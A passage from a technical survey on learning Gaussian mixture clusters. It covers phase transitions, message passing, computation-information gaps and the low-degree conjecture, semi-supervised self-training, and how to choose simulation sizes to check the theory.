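With a variance of 0.22 along B, the overlap starts to rise continuously at α = 1.643, the variance threshold, and then jumps at α = 1.704. In 1,000 dimensions the two transitions are 61 examples apart. This sequence occurs when the variance is between about 0.19 and 0.23. For larger variances the jump disappears, and for smaller ones it comes before the variance threshold and replaces the continuous start.

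The correct branch is again the one with the lowest free energy. Some of the other solutions have negative entropy, which is impossible because the entropy here is the logarithm of the number of candidate directions. All the solutions that have negative entropy or break the limit on information per example also have higher free energy, so the free-energy criterion already excludes them.

*Bayes-optimal performance in a discrete space*, by Copelli, Van den Broeck and Opper, compares optimised cost functions with Bayesian learning in this setting, requiring the estimate itself to have components of equal size. The best such estimate takes the sign of each component of the posterior mean. The best cost function never does better than this, and usually does worse. If the overlap it achieves rises continuously from zero, the rise begins only at π/2 times the variance threshold, so a threshold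 of 4 becomes 6.3.

### When the variance along B is exactly 1

If ρ² + σ² = 1, the data have the same variance in every direction, so principal component analysis cannot find B. The third moment along B is zero by symmetry, so the first moment that differs from a round cloud's is the fourth, which is 3 − 2ρ⁴ instead of 3.

The two peaks are still there, and the replica formulas predict a jump at a finite α. At σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.866, the Bayesian overlap jumps from zero to about 0.96 at α ≈ 13.1. Learning therefore does not require variance, but without it the learner needs about three times as many examples as at ρ = 1.1.

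This combination of ρ and σ is normal when the learner does not know the covariance of the clouds. Davis, Díaz and Wang (2021), in *Clustering a mixture of Gaussians with unknown covariance*, consider two equal clouds that may be elongated in any direction. Rescaling the data until the total variance is 1 in every direction produces a pair of clouds with ρ² + σ² = 1, where the width σ depends on how well separated the original clouds were. A large variance in the raw data may reflect only the shape of the clouds, so it is not a reliable guide to where their centres lie.

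### How many examples fast algorithms need

Davis and colleagues first study an exhaustive method, which finds the division of the points into two groups that makes the data most probable. They prove that it reaches the best possible error rate when P is large compared with N log N and the clouds are far apart relative to their width. But there are 2ᴾ divisions to compare, and they know of no fast way to find the best one.

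Their fast method uses the fourth moment. It weights each rescaled point by |x|² − N and computes the matrix

S = (1/P) Σ (|x|² − N) xxᵀ.

The expected value of S is 2 in every direction perpendicular to B and 2 − 2ρ⁴ along B, so the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue estimates B. Up to logarithmic factors, the random error in S is of order N/√P, so the method needs P of order N². In 1,000 dimensions that is about a million examples, up to constants and logarithms, whereas in the replica calculation for σ = 0.5 the Bayesian jump occurs at 13,100.

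Nearly all of this effort goes into finding an initial guess. From a guess that labels enough of the points correctly, a simple iteration reaches the optimal error rate in about log P steps and needs only slightly more than N log N examples. Davis and colleagues tested four methods in small simulations. The number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to N for the exhaustive search, which they could run only up to 29 dimensions. It grew roughly as N² for the fourth-moment method and two other fast methods, which they ran up to 115 dimensions.

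In 2021, they conjectured that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in N and P can beat guessing with far fewer than N² examples. Their evidence comes from the limiting case σ = 0, where every point has a projection of exactly ±1 onto B. A broad family of spectral methods fails there below about N² examples, but this does not rule out that other kinds of algorithms could succeed with fewer.

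Computer scientists call the general problem non-Gaussian component analysis. The data are standard Gaussian in every direction except one, where the distribution has the same first m moments as a Gaussian but is not Gaussian. *On Learning Parallel Pancakes with Mostly Uniform Weights* (2025) treats thin parallel Gaussian layers as a special case. It cites a lower bound on the computation needed by statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. The bound grows as a power of N, with an exponent proportional to m. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) uses a 2023 version of this bound as its main tool for proving hardness.

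Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, extended such results to a stronger class of tests, which compute a polynomial of the data and check whether it is positive. With fewer than about N^(m/4) examples, any such test needs a polynomial whose degree grows as a power of N, which takes far too long to evaluate. For m = 8 the threshold is about N² examples, although a number proportional to N is enough in principle under mild conditions. Earlier bounds for weaker classes of algorithms had N^(m/2) instead. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the stronger tests can succeed with fewer examples than that, by constructing a case in which a polynomial of degree about log N needs only roughly N^(m/4).

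Their theorem gives only a weak bound for two symmetric clouds. The theorem requires m to be even, and the fourth moment already differs, so m can be at most 2. The bound is then about √N examples, which is fewer than any method needs. The N² figure for two clouds therefore still depends on the fourth-moment method and the evidence of Davis and colleagues.

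## More than two clouds: what is possible and what can be computed

For two round clouds, principal component analysis runs quickly and starts to learn at the same number of examples as the best possible method. With many round clouds, far fewer examples can be enough to determine the clouds than any known fast algorithm needs to find them.

### The model with K random centres

In *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering*, Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016) place K centres at random, with each coordinate an independent normal variable of variance s/N, so s measures the strength of the signal. Each point comes from a randomly chosen cloud and has standard normal noise in every direction. The centres lie about √s from the origin and about √(2s) from one another. With two clouds, the distance between centres is 2ρ, so s = 2ρ².

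The learner knows K and s but has no labels. It can find the overall mean by averaging all the points, but this doesn't show which points belong together. N and P again grow with α = P/N fixed, while K and s stay constant.

### Approximate message passing

The best method would compute the posterior probability that each point belongs to each cloud, which requires summing over Kᴾ possible assignments. Approximate message passing avoids this sum by alternating between two easy problems. It finds the centres by averaging, given the labels, and then finds the labels by Bayes' rule, given the centres.

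The algorithm keeps a list pⱼ of K membership probabilities for each point j. It also keeps a list vᵢ for each dimension i, containing its estimates of the K centres' i-th coordinates (before scaling by √(s/N)). It starts with all probabilities close to 1/K and repeats four steps.

1. For each dimension, add up the data weighted by the membership probabilities: Bᵢ = √(s/N) Σⱼ xᵢⱼpⱼ, minus a correction.
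2. Turn these sums into centre estimates, vᵢ = (I + A)⁻¹Bᵢ, where A = (s/N) Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ. This divides each sum by roughly the number of points behind it and shrinks the result towards zero, because the centres have a Gaussian prior.
3. Score each point against each centre: hⱼ = √(s/N) Σᵢ xᵢⱼvᵢ, minus another correction.
4. Turn the scores into new probabilities. The probability of cloud k is proportional to exp(hⱼₖ − Cₖₖ/2), where C = (s/N) Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

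Step 1 estimates the centres using each point's data, weighted by its old probabilities. Without the corrections, step 3 would count that point's own contribution as extra evidence for those same probabilities. The second correction subtracts this extra evidence, and the first removes the corresponding feedback from the centre estimates.

### A recursion in one variable

Because the corrections keep the errors Gaussian, two numbers are enough to follow the algorithm when N is large. The first, b, measures the labels. It is 0 when every point has probability 1/K for every cloud and 1 when all the labels are certain and correct. The second is the overlap R between the estimated and true centres, both measured from the overall mean. One round of the algorithm gives

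R² = αsb/(K + αsb), then b = G(sR²).

R² again follows the averaging curve. With perfect labels, each centre is an average over P/K points, and uncertain labels reduce the useful number of points by the factor b.

In the formula for b, write a for sR². A point's score for its own cloud is a + √a u₁, and its scores for the others are √a u₂, …, √a u_K, where the u's are independent standard normal variables. The algorithm gives the correct cloud the probability

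p = exp(a + √a u₁) / [exp(a + √a u₁) + exp(√a u₂) + … + exp(√a u_K)],

and G(a) = (K⟨p⟩ − 1)/(K − 1) rescales its average so that guessing counts as 0. Substituting R² into G leaves a recursion for b alone. Lesieur and colleagues evaluate G by drawing the u's at random. For K = 2, the solutions are those of Buhot and Gordon's equation 17 for round clouds, with b in place of T.

### Where learning starts, and when it jumps

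The value b = 0 always solves the recursion, because an algorithm without any idea of the labels learns nothing about the centres. To see whether a small b grows, we expand both formulas. For small a,

G(a) ≈ a/K + (K − 4)a²/(2K²),

and combining this with R² ≈ (αsb/K)(1 − αsb/K) gives

new b ≈ (αs²/K²) b + ½ (αs²/K²)² (K − 4 − 2K/s) b².

The first term decides whether learning starts, because each round multiplies a small b by αs²/K². The factor exceeds 1 when

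s > K/√α, or equivalently α > (K/s)².

With K = 2 and s = 2ρ² this is α > ρ⁻⁴, the threshold for two round clouds.

The second term decides how learning starts. At the threshold 2K/s equals 2√α, so the sign of the term is the sign of K − 4 − 2√α. If it is negative, growth slows as b rises, and just above the threshold b settles at a small value. If it is positive, growth speeds up and b runs away to a distant solution. The transition is therefore discontinuous when

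K > 4 + 2√α.

At α = 2 the boundary is K = 6.8, so six clouds give a smooth start and seven give a jump. Lesieur and colleagues found numerically that no jump occurs for smaller K.

The feedback between labels and centres is the same as for narrow clouds, but stronger with many clouds because the probabilities have further to rise. The probability of the correct cloud starts at 50% with two clouds and soon levels off, whereas with 100 clouds it starts at 1% and additional evidence keeps multiplying it until it is close to 100%. The term −2√α comes from the centre estimates, which improve less and less as b rises.

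Principal component analysis lacks this acceleration. It amounts to running the same inference with a Gaussian prior on the labels, so it ignores the fact that every point belongs to exactly one cloud. The formula for b becomes b = sR²/(K + sR²), and the solution is

R² = (αs² − K²)/(s(K + αs)).

This curve has the same threshold but rises from zero without a jump for every K. For two clouds, it is the principal-component curve already derived.

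In simulations with two clouds in 1,000 dimensions, Lesieur and colleagues could hardly distinguish the two methods. With 20 clouds in 10,000 dimensions, message passing was considerably better near the threshold. Even slightly below the threshold, it found some of the clouds, though this effect shrank as N grew.

### Easy, hard and impossible

When K exceeds 4 + 2√α, the recursion has two stable solutions over a range of s, one at b = 0 and the other with b close to 1. The one with the lower free energy describes the best possible method, regardless of computing time. Message passing without prior knowledge ends at b = 0 as long as that solution is stable. This gives three phases.

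- Easy: s is above K/√α, and message passing reaches the best possible accuracy.
- Hard: s is below K/√α, but the informative solution has the lower free energy. The data suffice to cluster better than chance, yet message passing learns nothing.
- Impossible: the uninformative solution has the lower free energy, and no method does better than chance.

For smaller K the hard phase is missing, and the other two meet at K/√α.

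A counting argument locates the boundary between hard and impossible when K is large. Under the correct grouping, the averages of the K clouds have NK coordinates in total, and the signal raises the variance of each by a factor 1 + g, with g = αs/K. When g is small, each coordinate adds about g²/4 to the log-probability of the data compared with pure noise. The total is Nα²s²/(4K). But there are about Kᴾ groupings, and the best of so many wrong ones can also look good by chance. The correct grouping stands out only if its advantage exceeds the logarithm of their number, αN ln K, which means

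α > 4K ln K/s².

Lesieur and colleagues obtain the same formula from the free energy.

For K = 100, fast methods need (K/s)² = 10,000/s² examples per dimension, while the information limit is about 5 times lower, at about 1,842/s². At s = 50, where the centres are ten cloud widths apart, fast methods need 4 examples per dimension and the limit is 0.74. In 100,000 dimensions, these correspond to 400,000 and 74,000 points. At α = 5, a little above the fast threshold, the recursion predicts that message passing assigns more than 99% of the points correctly. Principal component analysis followed by clustering in the reduced space assigns about 56% correctly.

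The formula for the information limit holds only for large K. At K = 8 it exceeds the fast threshold, which is impossible. At K = 100 and s = 50, using the exact gain per coordinate, ½[g − ln(1 + g)], instead of g²/4 raises the limit from 0.74 to 0.97 examples per dimension. Lesieur and colleagues say that Banks and Moore proved the formula, but Banks and Moore proved only two bounds on s, which differ by a factor of √2 when K is large, and left the exact constant as a conjecture. For the same K and s, the bounds place the limit between 0.37 and 1.13, still well below the fast threshold of 4.

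The gap closes when the clouds overlap strongly. For 100 clouds, the jump at the fast threshold disappears once s falls below 2.08, where the centres are about two widths apart. Learning then takes more than 2,300 examples per dimension, but message passing needs no more examples than the best method.

### Is the hard phase hard for every fast algorithm?

The failure of message passing is evidence about only one algorithm. Principal component analysis fails at the same point, which suggests the difficulty may be more general, but both methods work by repeatedly multiplying estimates by the data, so a different kind of algorithm might still succeed.

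Exact K-means succeeds in the hard phase. It finds the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from the points to their cloud averages. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering*, proved that it reaches the information limit up to a constant factor. Nobody knows a fast way to find that grouping. The problem is NP-hard, but NP-hardness concerns the worst possible data set and is weak evidence about random clouds.

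For random data, researchers instead prove that large families of algorithms fail. The most common family is low-degree polynomials, which are estimators of degree at most D in the NP data entries. Many fast algorithms are close to such polynomials when D is about ln P. Principal component analysis, for example, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the sample covariance matrix. Each multiplication raises the degree by two, and about ln N multiplications are usually enough.

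A polynomial cannot output a grouping directly, so the theorems use the simpler task of estimating x, which is 1 if the first two points share a cloud and 0 otherwise. Always answering 1/K gives a mean squared error of 1/K − 1/K². An algorithm that clusters well could have a much smaller error.

The 2024 paper showed that low-degree polynomials cannot noticeably improve on the constant answer below the fast threshold, up to powers of ln P and only for α ≤ 1. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Computational lower bounds in latent models*, removed both restrictions for K well below √P. Their bound on the error of every polynomial of degree D is

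error ≥ 1/K − (1/K²)[1 + ζ/(1 − √ζ)³], with ζ = αs²/K².

ζ is the growth factor of the recursion, so the bound applies right up to s = K/√α. For K = 100, halfway to this threshold (√ζ = ½), no such polynomial reduces the error by more than about 2%. *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (2025) proved equally sharp results for two related problems, including recovering a rank-one matrix from noise. Those results hold for polynomials of much higher degree, up to a small power of the problem size.

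These theorems describe extremely large data sets. The exact threshold in the 2025 bound requires P ≥ K²D¹⁸, which is already 2.6 billion points for K = 100 and D = 2.

They also show that the barrier is lower than K/√α when K is larger than √P. It then lies near s = √N, up to logarithmic factors. The squared distance between two points is about 2N within a cloud and 2N + 2s between clouds, with fluctuations of order √N. Once s is sufficiently far above √N, linking each point to its nearest neighbours recovers the clouds without averaging over a cloud. Even and colleagues conclude that the 2016 prediction, which assumed a fixed number of clouds, fails when K is this large.

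### The low-degree conjecture and its disproof

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if polynomials of degree slightly above the logarithm of the problem size cannot tell structured data from pure noise, then no polynomial-time algorithm can either. The conjecture assumes that the structure treats all parts of the data alike and that a fixed share of the data has been replaced with fresh noise.

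*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the standard version of the conjecture. The counterexample is a random graph with n vertices. Each vertex has a hidden list of zeros and ones that comes from an error-correcting code, and the lists of two vertices determine whether an edge joins them. In any set of edges up to a power of ln n in size, the edges look exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials detect nothing.

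A fast test nevertheless recognises the graph. It picks about ln n vertices as anchors and about √n others, and records which anchors each of the others is joined to. It extends each record with products of its entries and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the extended records are linearly dependent. In a graph of coin flips they are almost always independent. In the structured graph, the extended records that noise has not changed all lie in a low-dimensional space, so some must be dependent. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph and still works if a small enough fixed share of the edges is random. Mao also gives a version with Gaussian data.

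The theorems about polynomials still hold despite the counterexample, but the failure of low-degree polynomials alone no longer implies that a problem is hard. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) therefore presents its low-degree bounds as conjectural evidence about polynomial-time algorithms. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains easy to detect after noise is added, but leaves open how to state this condition.

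For round clouds with random centres, the case for a hard phase is still fairly strong. Nobody has found hidden algebraic structure in this model, its noise is far stronger than the small amount the rank test tolerates, and known algorithms succeed just above the range where the polynomials fail.

The case is weaker for two flat clouds with the same variance in every direction, because the N² conjecture of Davis and colleagues rests on the noiseless limit σ = 0. Mao points out that methods based on lattices and Gaussian elimination can beat low-degree predictions in noiseless problems, and one cited example is a clustering problem.

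### Centres that hide from principal component analysis

With K fixed and the centres placed at random, the clouds always stretch the data in some directions, but some other arrangements do not. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension*, take K perpendicular centres of equal length together with their opposites, which makes 2K clouds. If K = N, the data have the same variance in every direction, so principal component analysis cannot find the centres from any number of points, just as for two flat clouds with ρ² + σ² = 1.

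In this arrangement, up to logarithmic factors, low-degree polynomials fail when s is below the smaller of K/P^(1/4) and √K. Clustering at a small s therefore takes about (K/s)⁴ points, whereas the formula for random centres gives N(K/s)². For K = N, Carpentier and Verzelen constructed an algorithm, related to fourth-moment methods, that matches the barrier.

### More clouds than dimensions

Principal component analysis also fails for random centres when K is much larger than N, because the centres are spread almost evenly over all directions. The small differences in variance between directions then carry little information about any one cloud. In this regime, methods based on distances or variances need s of order √N, however many points there are. Algorithms that use higher moments succeed at much smaller s, but their guarantees require P to be a large, unspecified power of NK.

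Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, determined how many points low-degree polynomials need in this range. Write K = N^(p/2), with p above 2, and let q be p rounded up to a whole number. Up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of K, the polynomials start to succeed at

s = √N × min{1, (K²/P)^(1/q)}.

When s is only slightly larger than a constant, this means

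P ≈ K²N^(q/2) = K³N^((q−p)/2).

The sample size therefore always lies between K³ and K³√N. For K = N^1.25, we have p = 2.5 and q = 3, so the polynomials need about N⁴ points. Without limits on computing time, about N^2.25 would be enough. In 100 dimensions with 316 clouds, N⁴ is 100 million and N^2.25 is about 32,000, though the neglected factors could matter a lot when N is this small.

The number q is the lowest order of moments that helps. Order 2 means variances and covariances, order 3 means averages of products of three coordinates, and so on. A polynomial built from moments of order q has to satisfy two conditions:

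P s^q ≥ K²N^(q/2) and N^(q/2) ≥ K.

The first condition requires the signal to exceed the noise in the points, and more points always help. The second requires the signal to exceed the random variation from the positions of all the other centres, and it does not depend on P. When K is above N, the second condition rules out order 2, which is why principal component analysis fails. The lowest order that passes is the best choice because it needs the fewest points.

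The lower bound also holds for whole-number values of p, but the matching upper bound does not. As K grows past N^(q/2), moments of order q stop being useful and the threshold jumps to the value for order q + 1. At that point, the two bounds on s differ by a power of P/K².

The upper bound also concerns polynomials rather than fast algorithms. Evaluating the successful polynomial term by term takes longer than any fixed power of the problem size, and no one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can cluster with this many points. The theorem therefore supports a gap between what is possible and what can be computed quickly, but it does not settle how many points a fast algorithm would need.

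Points around random centres can be harder to cluster than points around designed ones. In *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026), the centres come from an error-correcting code, and their low-order moments match those of random signs exactly. For K slightly above N², the match extends to order 5, and the lower bound for small s is about K²N^1.5 points. Random centres need about K²N^2.5, although none of their moments match exactly. The likely reason is that the first informative moments of the designed centres are concentrated in a few large entries, which are easy to find. Carpentier and Verzelen conjecture that about K²N² points are enough for the designed centres.

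Adding the opposite of every random centre makes the task even harder, because all odd moments then vanish and q must be even. For small s, the lower bound then comes close to K³N when p is just above an even number. Carpentier and Verzelen suggest that about K³N points may be enough for every arrangement of the centres.

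## Partly labelled clouds: what unlabelled examples add

Labelled points from two round clouds help at any α, but unlabelled points alone are useless until α exceeds ρ⁻⁴. Lelarge and Miolane calculated the lowest possible error for partly labelled data, where each point keeps its label with probability η.

### The error formula

The noise variance in their model equals 1/ρ², and their variable q is the squared overlap R² of the best estimate. The best overlap comes from the q between 0 and 1 that minimises

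f(q) = −½[q + ln(1 − q)] + (αρ²/2)(1 − q) + α(1 − η) i(ρ²q),

and the error is Φ(−ρ√q). The function

i(γ) = γ − ⟨ln cosh(γ + √γ u)⟩, with u standard normal,

is the mutual information between a ±1 label and a noisy projection of its point. It rises from 0, when the projection carries no information about the label, to ln 2, when it determines the label.

The first term, which also appears in the free energy for narrow clouds, is the penalty for precision and grows without limit as q approaches 1. The middle term decreases linearly with q and represents the benefit of a better direction when all the labels are known. The last term cancels part of that benefit because the learner must infer a fraction 1 − η of the labels.

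Setting the derivative of f to zero gives

R² = αρ²b/(1 + αρ²b), with b = η + (1 − η)T and T = ⟨tanh(ρ²R² + ρRu)⟩.

This is the averaging curve with α replaced by bα. A labelled point counts as one example and an unlabelled point as a fraction T of one, where T again measures how well the learner guesses labels. When η = 1, b = 1 and the curve reduces to the fully labelled one.

### How a few labels remove the threshold

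For small γ, i(γ) is about γ/2. Without labels, the last term of f therefore cancels the slope of the middle term at q = 0, so the minimum can stay at q = 0. If a share η of the points have labels, a slope of −αρ²η/2 remains, so the minimum lies above q = 0 for every α. Lelarge and Miolane also prove that f has only one stationary point when η is above zero, so the learning curve for partly labelled round clouds never jumps.

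The labels work by breaking the tie between B and −B. The average of the labelled points leans slightly towards B, and the unlabelled points can amplify this lean. When R is small, each round of guessing labels multiplies R² by about αρ⁴. Below the unsupervised threshold this factor is less than 1, and the contributions of successive rounds add up to a geometric series:

R² ≈ αρ²η/(1 − αρ⁴).

With half the threshold number of examples, adding the unlabelled points doubles the R² that a few labelled points achieve alone. This factor grows as α approaches the threshold, where R² becomes proportional to √η instead of η. At ρ = 1 and α = 1, with 1% of the points labelled, the lowest achievable error is 39.7%, compared with 46.0% if the learner discards the unlabelled points.

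In the theorem, N goes to infinity first, so even a tiny η means an unlimited number of labels. Above the threshold the learner needs far fewer, because the unlabelled points already give a direction and it needs labels only to tell which end is +1.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, give the error for m labelled points and unlimited unlabelled ones. The learner knows the line through the centres and picks its sign from the labelled points. It picks the wrong sign with probability p = Φ(−ρ√m), which turns the floor error e = Φ(−ρ) into 1 − e. On average the error is

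e + p − 2ep.

At ρ = 1, one label gives an error of 26.7%, four give 17.4% and nine give 16.0%, while the lowest possible error is 15.9%. These errors don't depend on the number of dimensions, N. Below the threshold, however, a fixed number of labels becomes useless as N grows, so the number of labels has to grow in proportion to N.

### Which labels help most, and when unlabelled points help

Lelarge and Miolane plot two cases. In one, α = 1 and the noise variance is 0.9, so ρ is about 1.05 and the unsupervised threshold is at α = 0.81. The unlabelled points alone are therefore just enough to learn something. The formula gives the following errors.

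| Share labelled, η | Labelled points only | All points, best method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 50.0% | 36.8% |
| 0.05 | 40.4% | 31.8% |
| 0.1 | 36.9% | 29.9% |
| 0.2 | 32.7% | 27.7% |
| 0.5 | 26.4% | 24.6% |
| 1 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Labelling the first 10% of the points reduces the best error by 6.9 percentage points, while labelling the last 50% reduces it by only 2.4. The first labels help more partly because they make the unlabelled points more useful. T, the fraction of a labelled point that each unlabelled point is equivalent to, rises from 0.10 in the limit of no labels to 0.22 when a tenth of the points have labels. So in 1,000 dimensions, 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled points are as good as 300 labelled ones.

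In the other case α = 1 and η = 0.2, while the separation varies. The unsupervised threshold is now at ρ = 1.

| ρ² | Unlabelled only | Labelled fifth only | Both | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 41.6% | 40.8% | 34.2% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 30.1% | 24.0% |
| 1.2 | 32.4% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 20.9% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% |

("Unlabelled only" means all the points with their labels removed.)

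Lelarge and Miolane conclude that combining labelled and unlabelled data clearly beats using either alone only in a narrow range around the threshold. At ρ² = 1.2 the combination beats the better of the two by 5.6 points, but at 0.5 and 2 the advantage is less than one point. Unlabelled examples add little when the clouds overlap strongly, and labels are almost unnecessary when the clouds are well separated.

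Compared with using the labelled fifth alone, however, adding the unlabelled examples gives a larger benefit at ρ² = 2 (8.3 points) than at the threshold (4.1 points).

### Self-training that reaches the best error

The formula describes a learner that knows ρ and the shape of the clouds, and extra points never raise such a learner's error on average. Real learners have no such guarantee, and Lelarge and Miolane cite earlier work in which unlabelled data raised the error because the assumed model was wrong. They also note that when labels are scarce, there are too few to set aside for tuning a method.

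For round clouds, though, a fast algorithm should reach the optimum. It is a form of self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled points and then trains on these pseudo-labels. The algorithm starts from the average of the labelled points. In each round, it replaces every missing label with its expected value, tanh(ρRt), where t is the point's projection onto J, and then averages again. The averaging uses the same kind of message-passing corrections as for many clouds.

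Each round then puts the current R into b and computes the next R from the formula above. The iteration has only one fixed point, so it cannot get stuck at a worse one. In the first of the two cases, with a tenth of the points labelled, the error falls from 36.9% to 33.0%, 31.2% and 30.4% in successive rounds, and settles at 29.9%.

Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, proved a recursion of this form for a related problem, in which every point has a label ŷ but each label is wrong with probability p. They also derived the best way to combine the given label with the model's own prediction. For balanced clouds the new training target is

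tanh(ρRt + ½ŷ ln[(1 − p)/p]).

The evidence from the projection adds to the evidence from the given label. Two earlier heuristics use less of this evidence. One trains only on the predicted labels, and the other keeps only the points whose predicted and given labels agree. At ρ = 1 and α = 1, with a fifth of the labels wrong, plain averaging has an error of 30.3%. Repeated retraining with the best targets lowers it to 28.4%, which is less than a third of the way to the 24.0% that correct labels would give.

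### Self-training with an ordinary loss function

Practitioners more often minimise a standard loss in each round. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analyses this version with the replica method, assuming a new batch of unlabelled points for every round. Its predictions agree well with simulations in 8,192 dimensions.

The best settings depend on the number of rounds. With only a few, it helps to use nearly definite pseudo-labels and leave out points close to the boundary. With many, soft pseudo-labels and a weak ridge penalty work better, so that the classifier changes only a little in each round.

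The square loss shows why such small changes help. If the targets are the old model's outputs, an unpenalised fit just reproduces the old weights. A weak penalty λ shrinks them, but it shrinks them less in directions where the data vary more. The variance is 1 + ρ² along B and 1 elsewhere, so the weight vector slowly turns towards B. In Takahashi's closed-form solution, rewritten for noise of variance 1 and balanced clouds, each round multiplies R²/(1 − R²) by

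exp(λ/τ), with τ = ½(α_U − 1)(1 + 1/ρ²),

where α_U is the number of examples per dimension in one batch. The solution requires α_U above 1, and in the numerical results for the logistic loss, self-training also failed badly when the batches were too small.

This process adds almost no noise, but it uses a lot of data. At ρ = 1, α_U = 2 and λ = 0.01, doubling R²/(1 − R²) takes about 70 rounds, or 140 examples per dimension. Principal component analysis on the same data would reach an overlap of 0.99 without any labels.

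Takahashi also found that, for balanced clouds and many rounds, self-training performs almost as well as supervised training on the same total number of points with true labels. This doesn't show that a pseudo-label is as good as a true one, because with so many points there is little left for true labels to improve. With 0.5 labelled examples per dimension, 16 batches at α_U = 2 and a noise variance of 0.75², full supervision can reach an error of 9.3%, and the lowest possible error is 9.1%.

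Clouds of unequal size cause more trouble, because the penalty does not apply to the offset and the resulting imbalance grows with each round. To correct this, Takahashi fixes the offset at its value from the labelled data and makes the pseudo-labels gradually more definite. In the replica calculation, this performed nearly as well as full supervision even when one cloud held 80% of the points.

### Pseudo-labels inside a transformer

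Li and colleagues asked whether a neural network can learn to do something similar by itself. They studied attention models, which are simplified versions of the transformers behind language models. Such a model takes a whole partly labelled data set as input and must classify one further point without changing its weights. It is first trained on many such data sets, each with its own direction B.

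A model with one layer of linear attention learns to average the labelled points and ignores the unlabelled ones. In experiments with ten dimensions and ρ = 1, its accuracy with ten labelled points stayed the same when Li and colleagues added about 10,000 unlabelled ones. Deeper models did benefit from the unlabelled points. If X is the table of points and y the list of labels, with 0 for a missing label, the labelled average is proportional to Xᵀy. Multiplying this estimate by XᵀX amounts to one round of pseudo-labelling. Multiplying by X projects each point onto the estimate, and multiplying by Xᵀ then averages the points using those projections as labels. Two layers can perform up to three such rounds, and five layers up to 120.

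The five-layer linear model performed about as well as a weighted combination of the labelled average and the leading eigenvector. A full transformer did better and approached Lelarge and Miolane's curve as the number of labels grew. It fell short of the curve with only about one label, which is unsurprising because the curve assumes an unlimited number of labels.

Li and colleagues then applied repeated pseudo-labelling to an existing model for tabular data. Five rounds raised average accuracy across 17 real data sets from 68.8% to 73.2%, although accuracy fell on two of them.

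### Borrowing labels from a related task

Labels from another task can also replace missing ones. In *Asymptotic Bayes risk of semi-supervised multitask learning on Gaussian mixture*, Nguyen and Couillet (2023) extended the two-cloud model to several tasks. Each task has its own pair of clouds, its own separating direction and its own share of labelled examples. The cosine c between two tasks' separating directions measures how similar the tasks are. The derivation relies on a physics argument that is not fully rigorous.

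Suppose the source task has all its labels, and averaging reaches an overlap r on it. For the target task, their equations then reduce to

R² = 1 − v/(1 + αρ²bv), with v = 1 − c²r²,

where α, ρ and b belong to the target. Without any target data this gives R = cr, the overlap from using the source's direction unchanged. If c = 0, then v = 1 and we are back at the formula for a single task.

In one of their examples, both tasks have ρ = 2. The source is fully labelled with α = 0.2, and the target is unlabelled with α = 0.1. The best error on the target falls from 24.5% when the tasks are unrelated to 15.4% at c = 0.5, 10.2% at c = 0.8 and 7.3% when the two directions coincide.

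Tasks can help each other even if none of them has labels. For k equally similar tasks of the same size and separation, the stability condition of Nguyen and Couillet gives the threshold

α_c = ρ⁻⁴/(1 + (k − 1)c²).

With ten tasks and c = 0.5, each task therefore needs 31% as many examples as it would alone. Tasks linked by non-zero correlations, directly or through other tasks, all cross the threshold together. Labelling a fixed share of the points in any one of these tasks removes the threshold for all of them.

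A source task helps most when the target has few labels, lies near its unsupervised threshold and is harder than the source. For an unlabelled target at ρ = 1 and α = 1, a fully labelled source with ρ² = 2, α = 1 and c = 0.8 lowers the best error from 50% to 23.4%. This is slightly better than the 24.0% from labelling every target point instead.

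## Checking the predictions: finite samples and real data

The learning curves in theory papers assume infinitely many dimensions and data drawn from the stated clouds. A simulation with a finite number of dimensions N tests the first assumption, and a comparison with real data tests the second.

### Choosing N and the number of repeats

A simulation draws a direction B and a training set, fits the classifier and measures the overlap R. The programmer knows B, so for round clouds Φ(−ρR) gives the exact error of each fitted classifier. Counting mistakes on a test set instead would only add noise, about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 test points and an error near 24%.

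For the averaging rule at ρ = 1 and α = 1, the error varies between training sets by 0.42 points at N = 1,000, and about 18 training sets reduce the uncertainty of the mean to 0.1 points. At N = 100 the same precision takes about 180 training sets, but each has a hundredth of the entries, so the smaller simulation takes a tenth of the computation. It is also accurate enough, because expanding R in powers of 1/N shows that the mean error at N = 100 differs from the limit by less than 0.01 points.

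Published checks use similar sizes. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* averaged over 100 training sets in 1,000 dimensions, and Adomaityte and colleagues averaged over 20 to 50. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) used only 200 dimensions, with 100 training sets. All three report close agreement with their formulas, but they show it in plots and give no numerical deviations. For the averaging rule, 100 training sets at N = 200 and 20 at N = 1,000 would both give an uncertainty of about 0.1 points.

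More repeats reduce the random error in a simulation, and a larger N reduces the finite-size shift. If the result still differs from the prediction after both changes, the gap points to a mistake in the formula or the program.

### How a finite N rounds off a threshold

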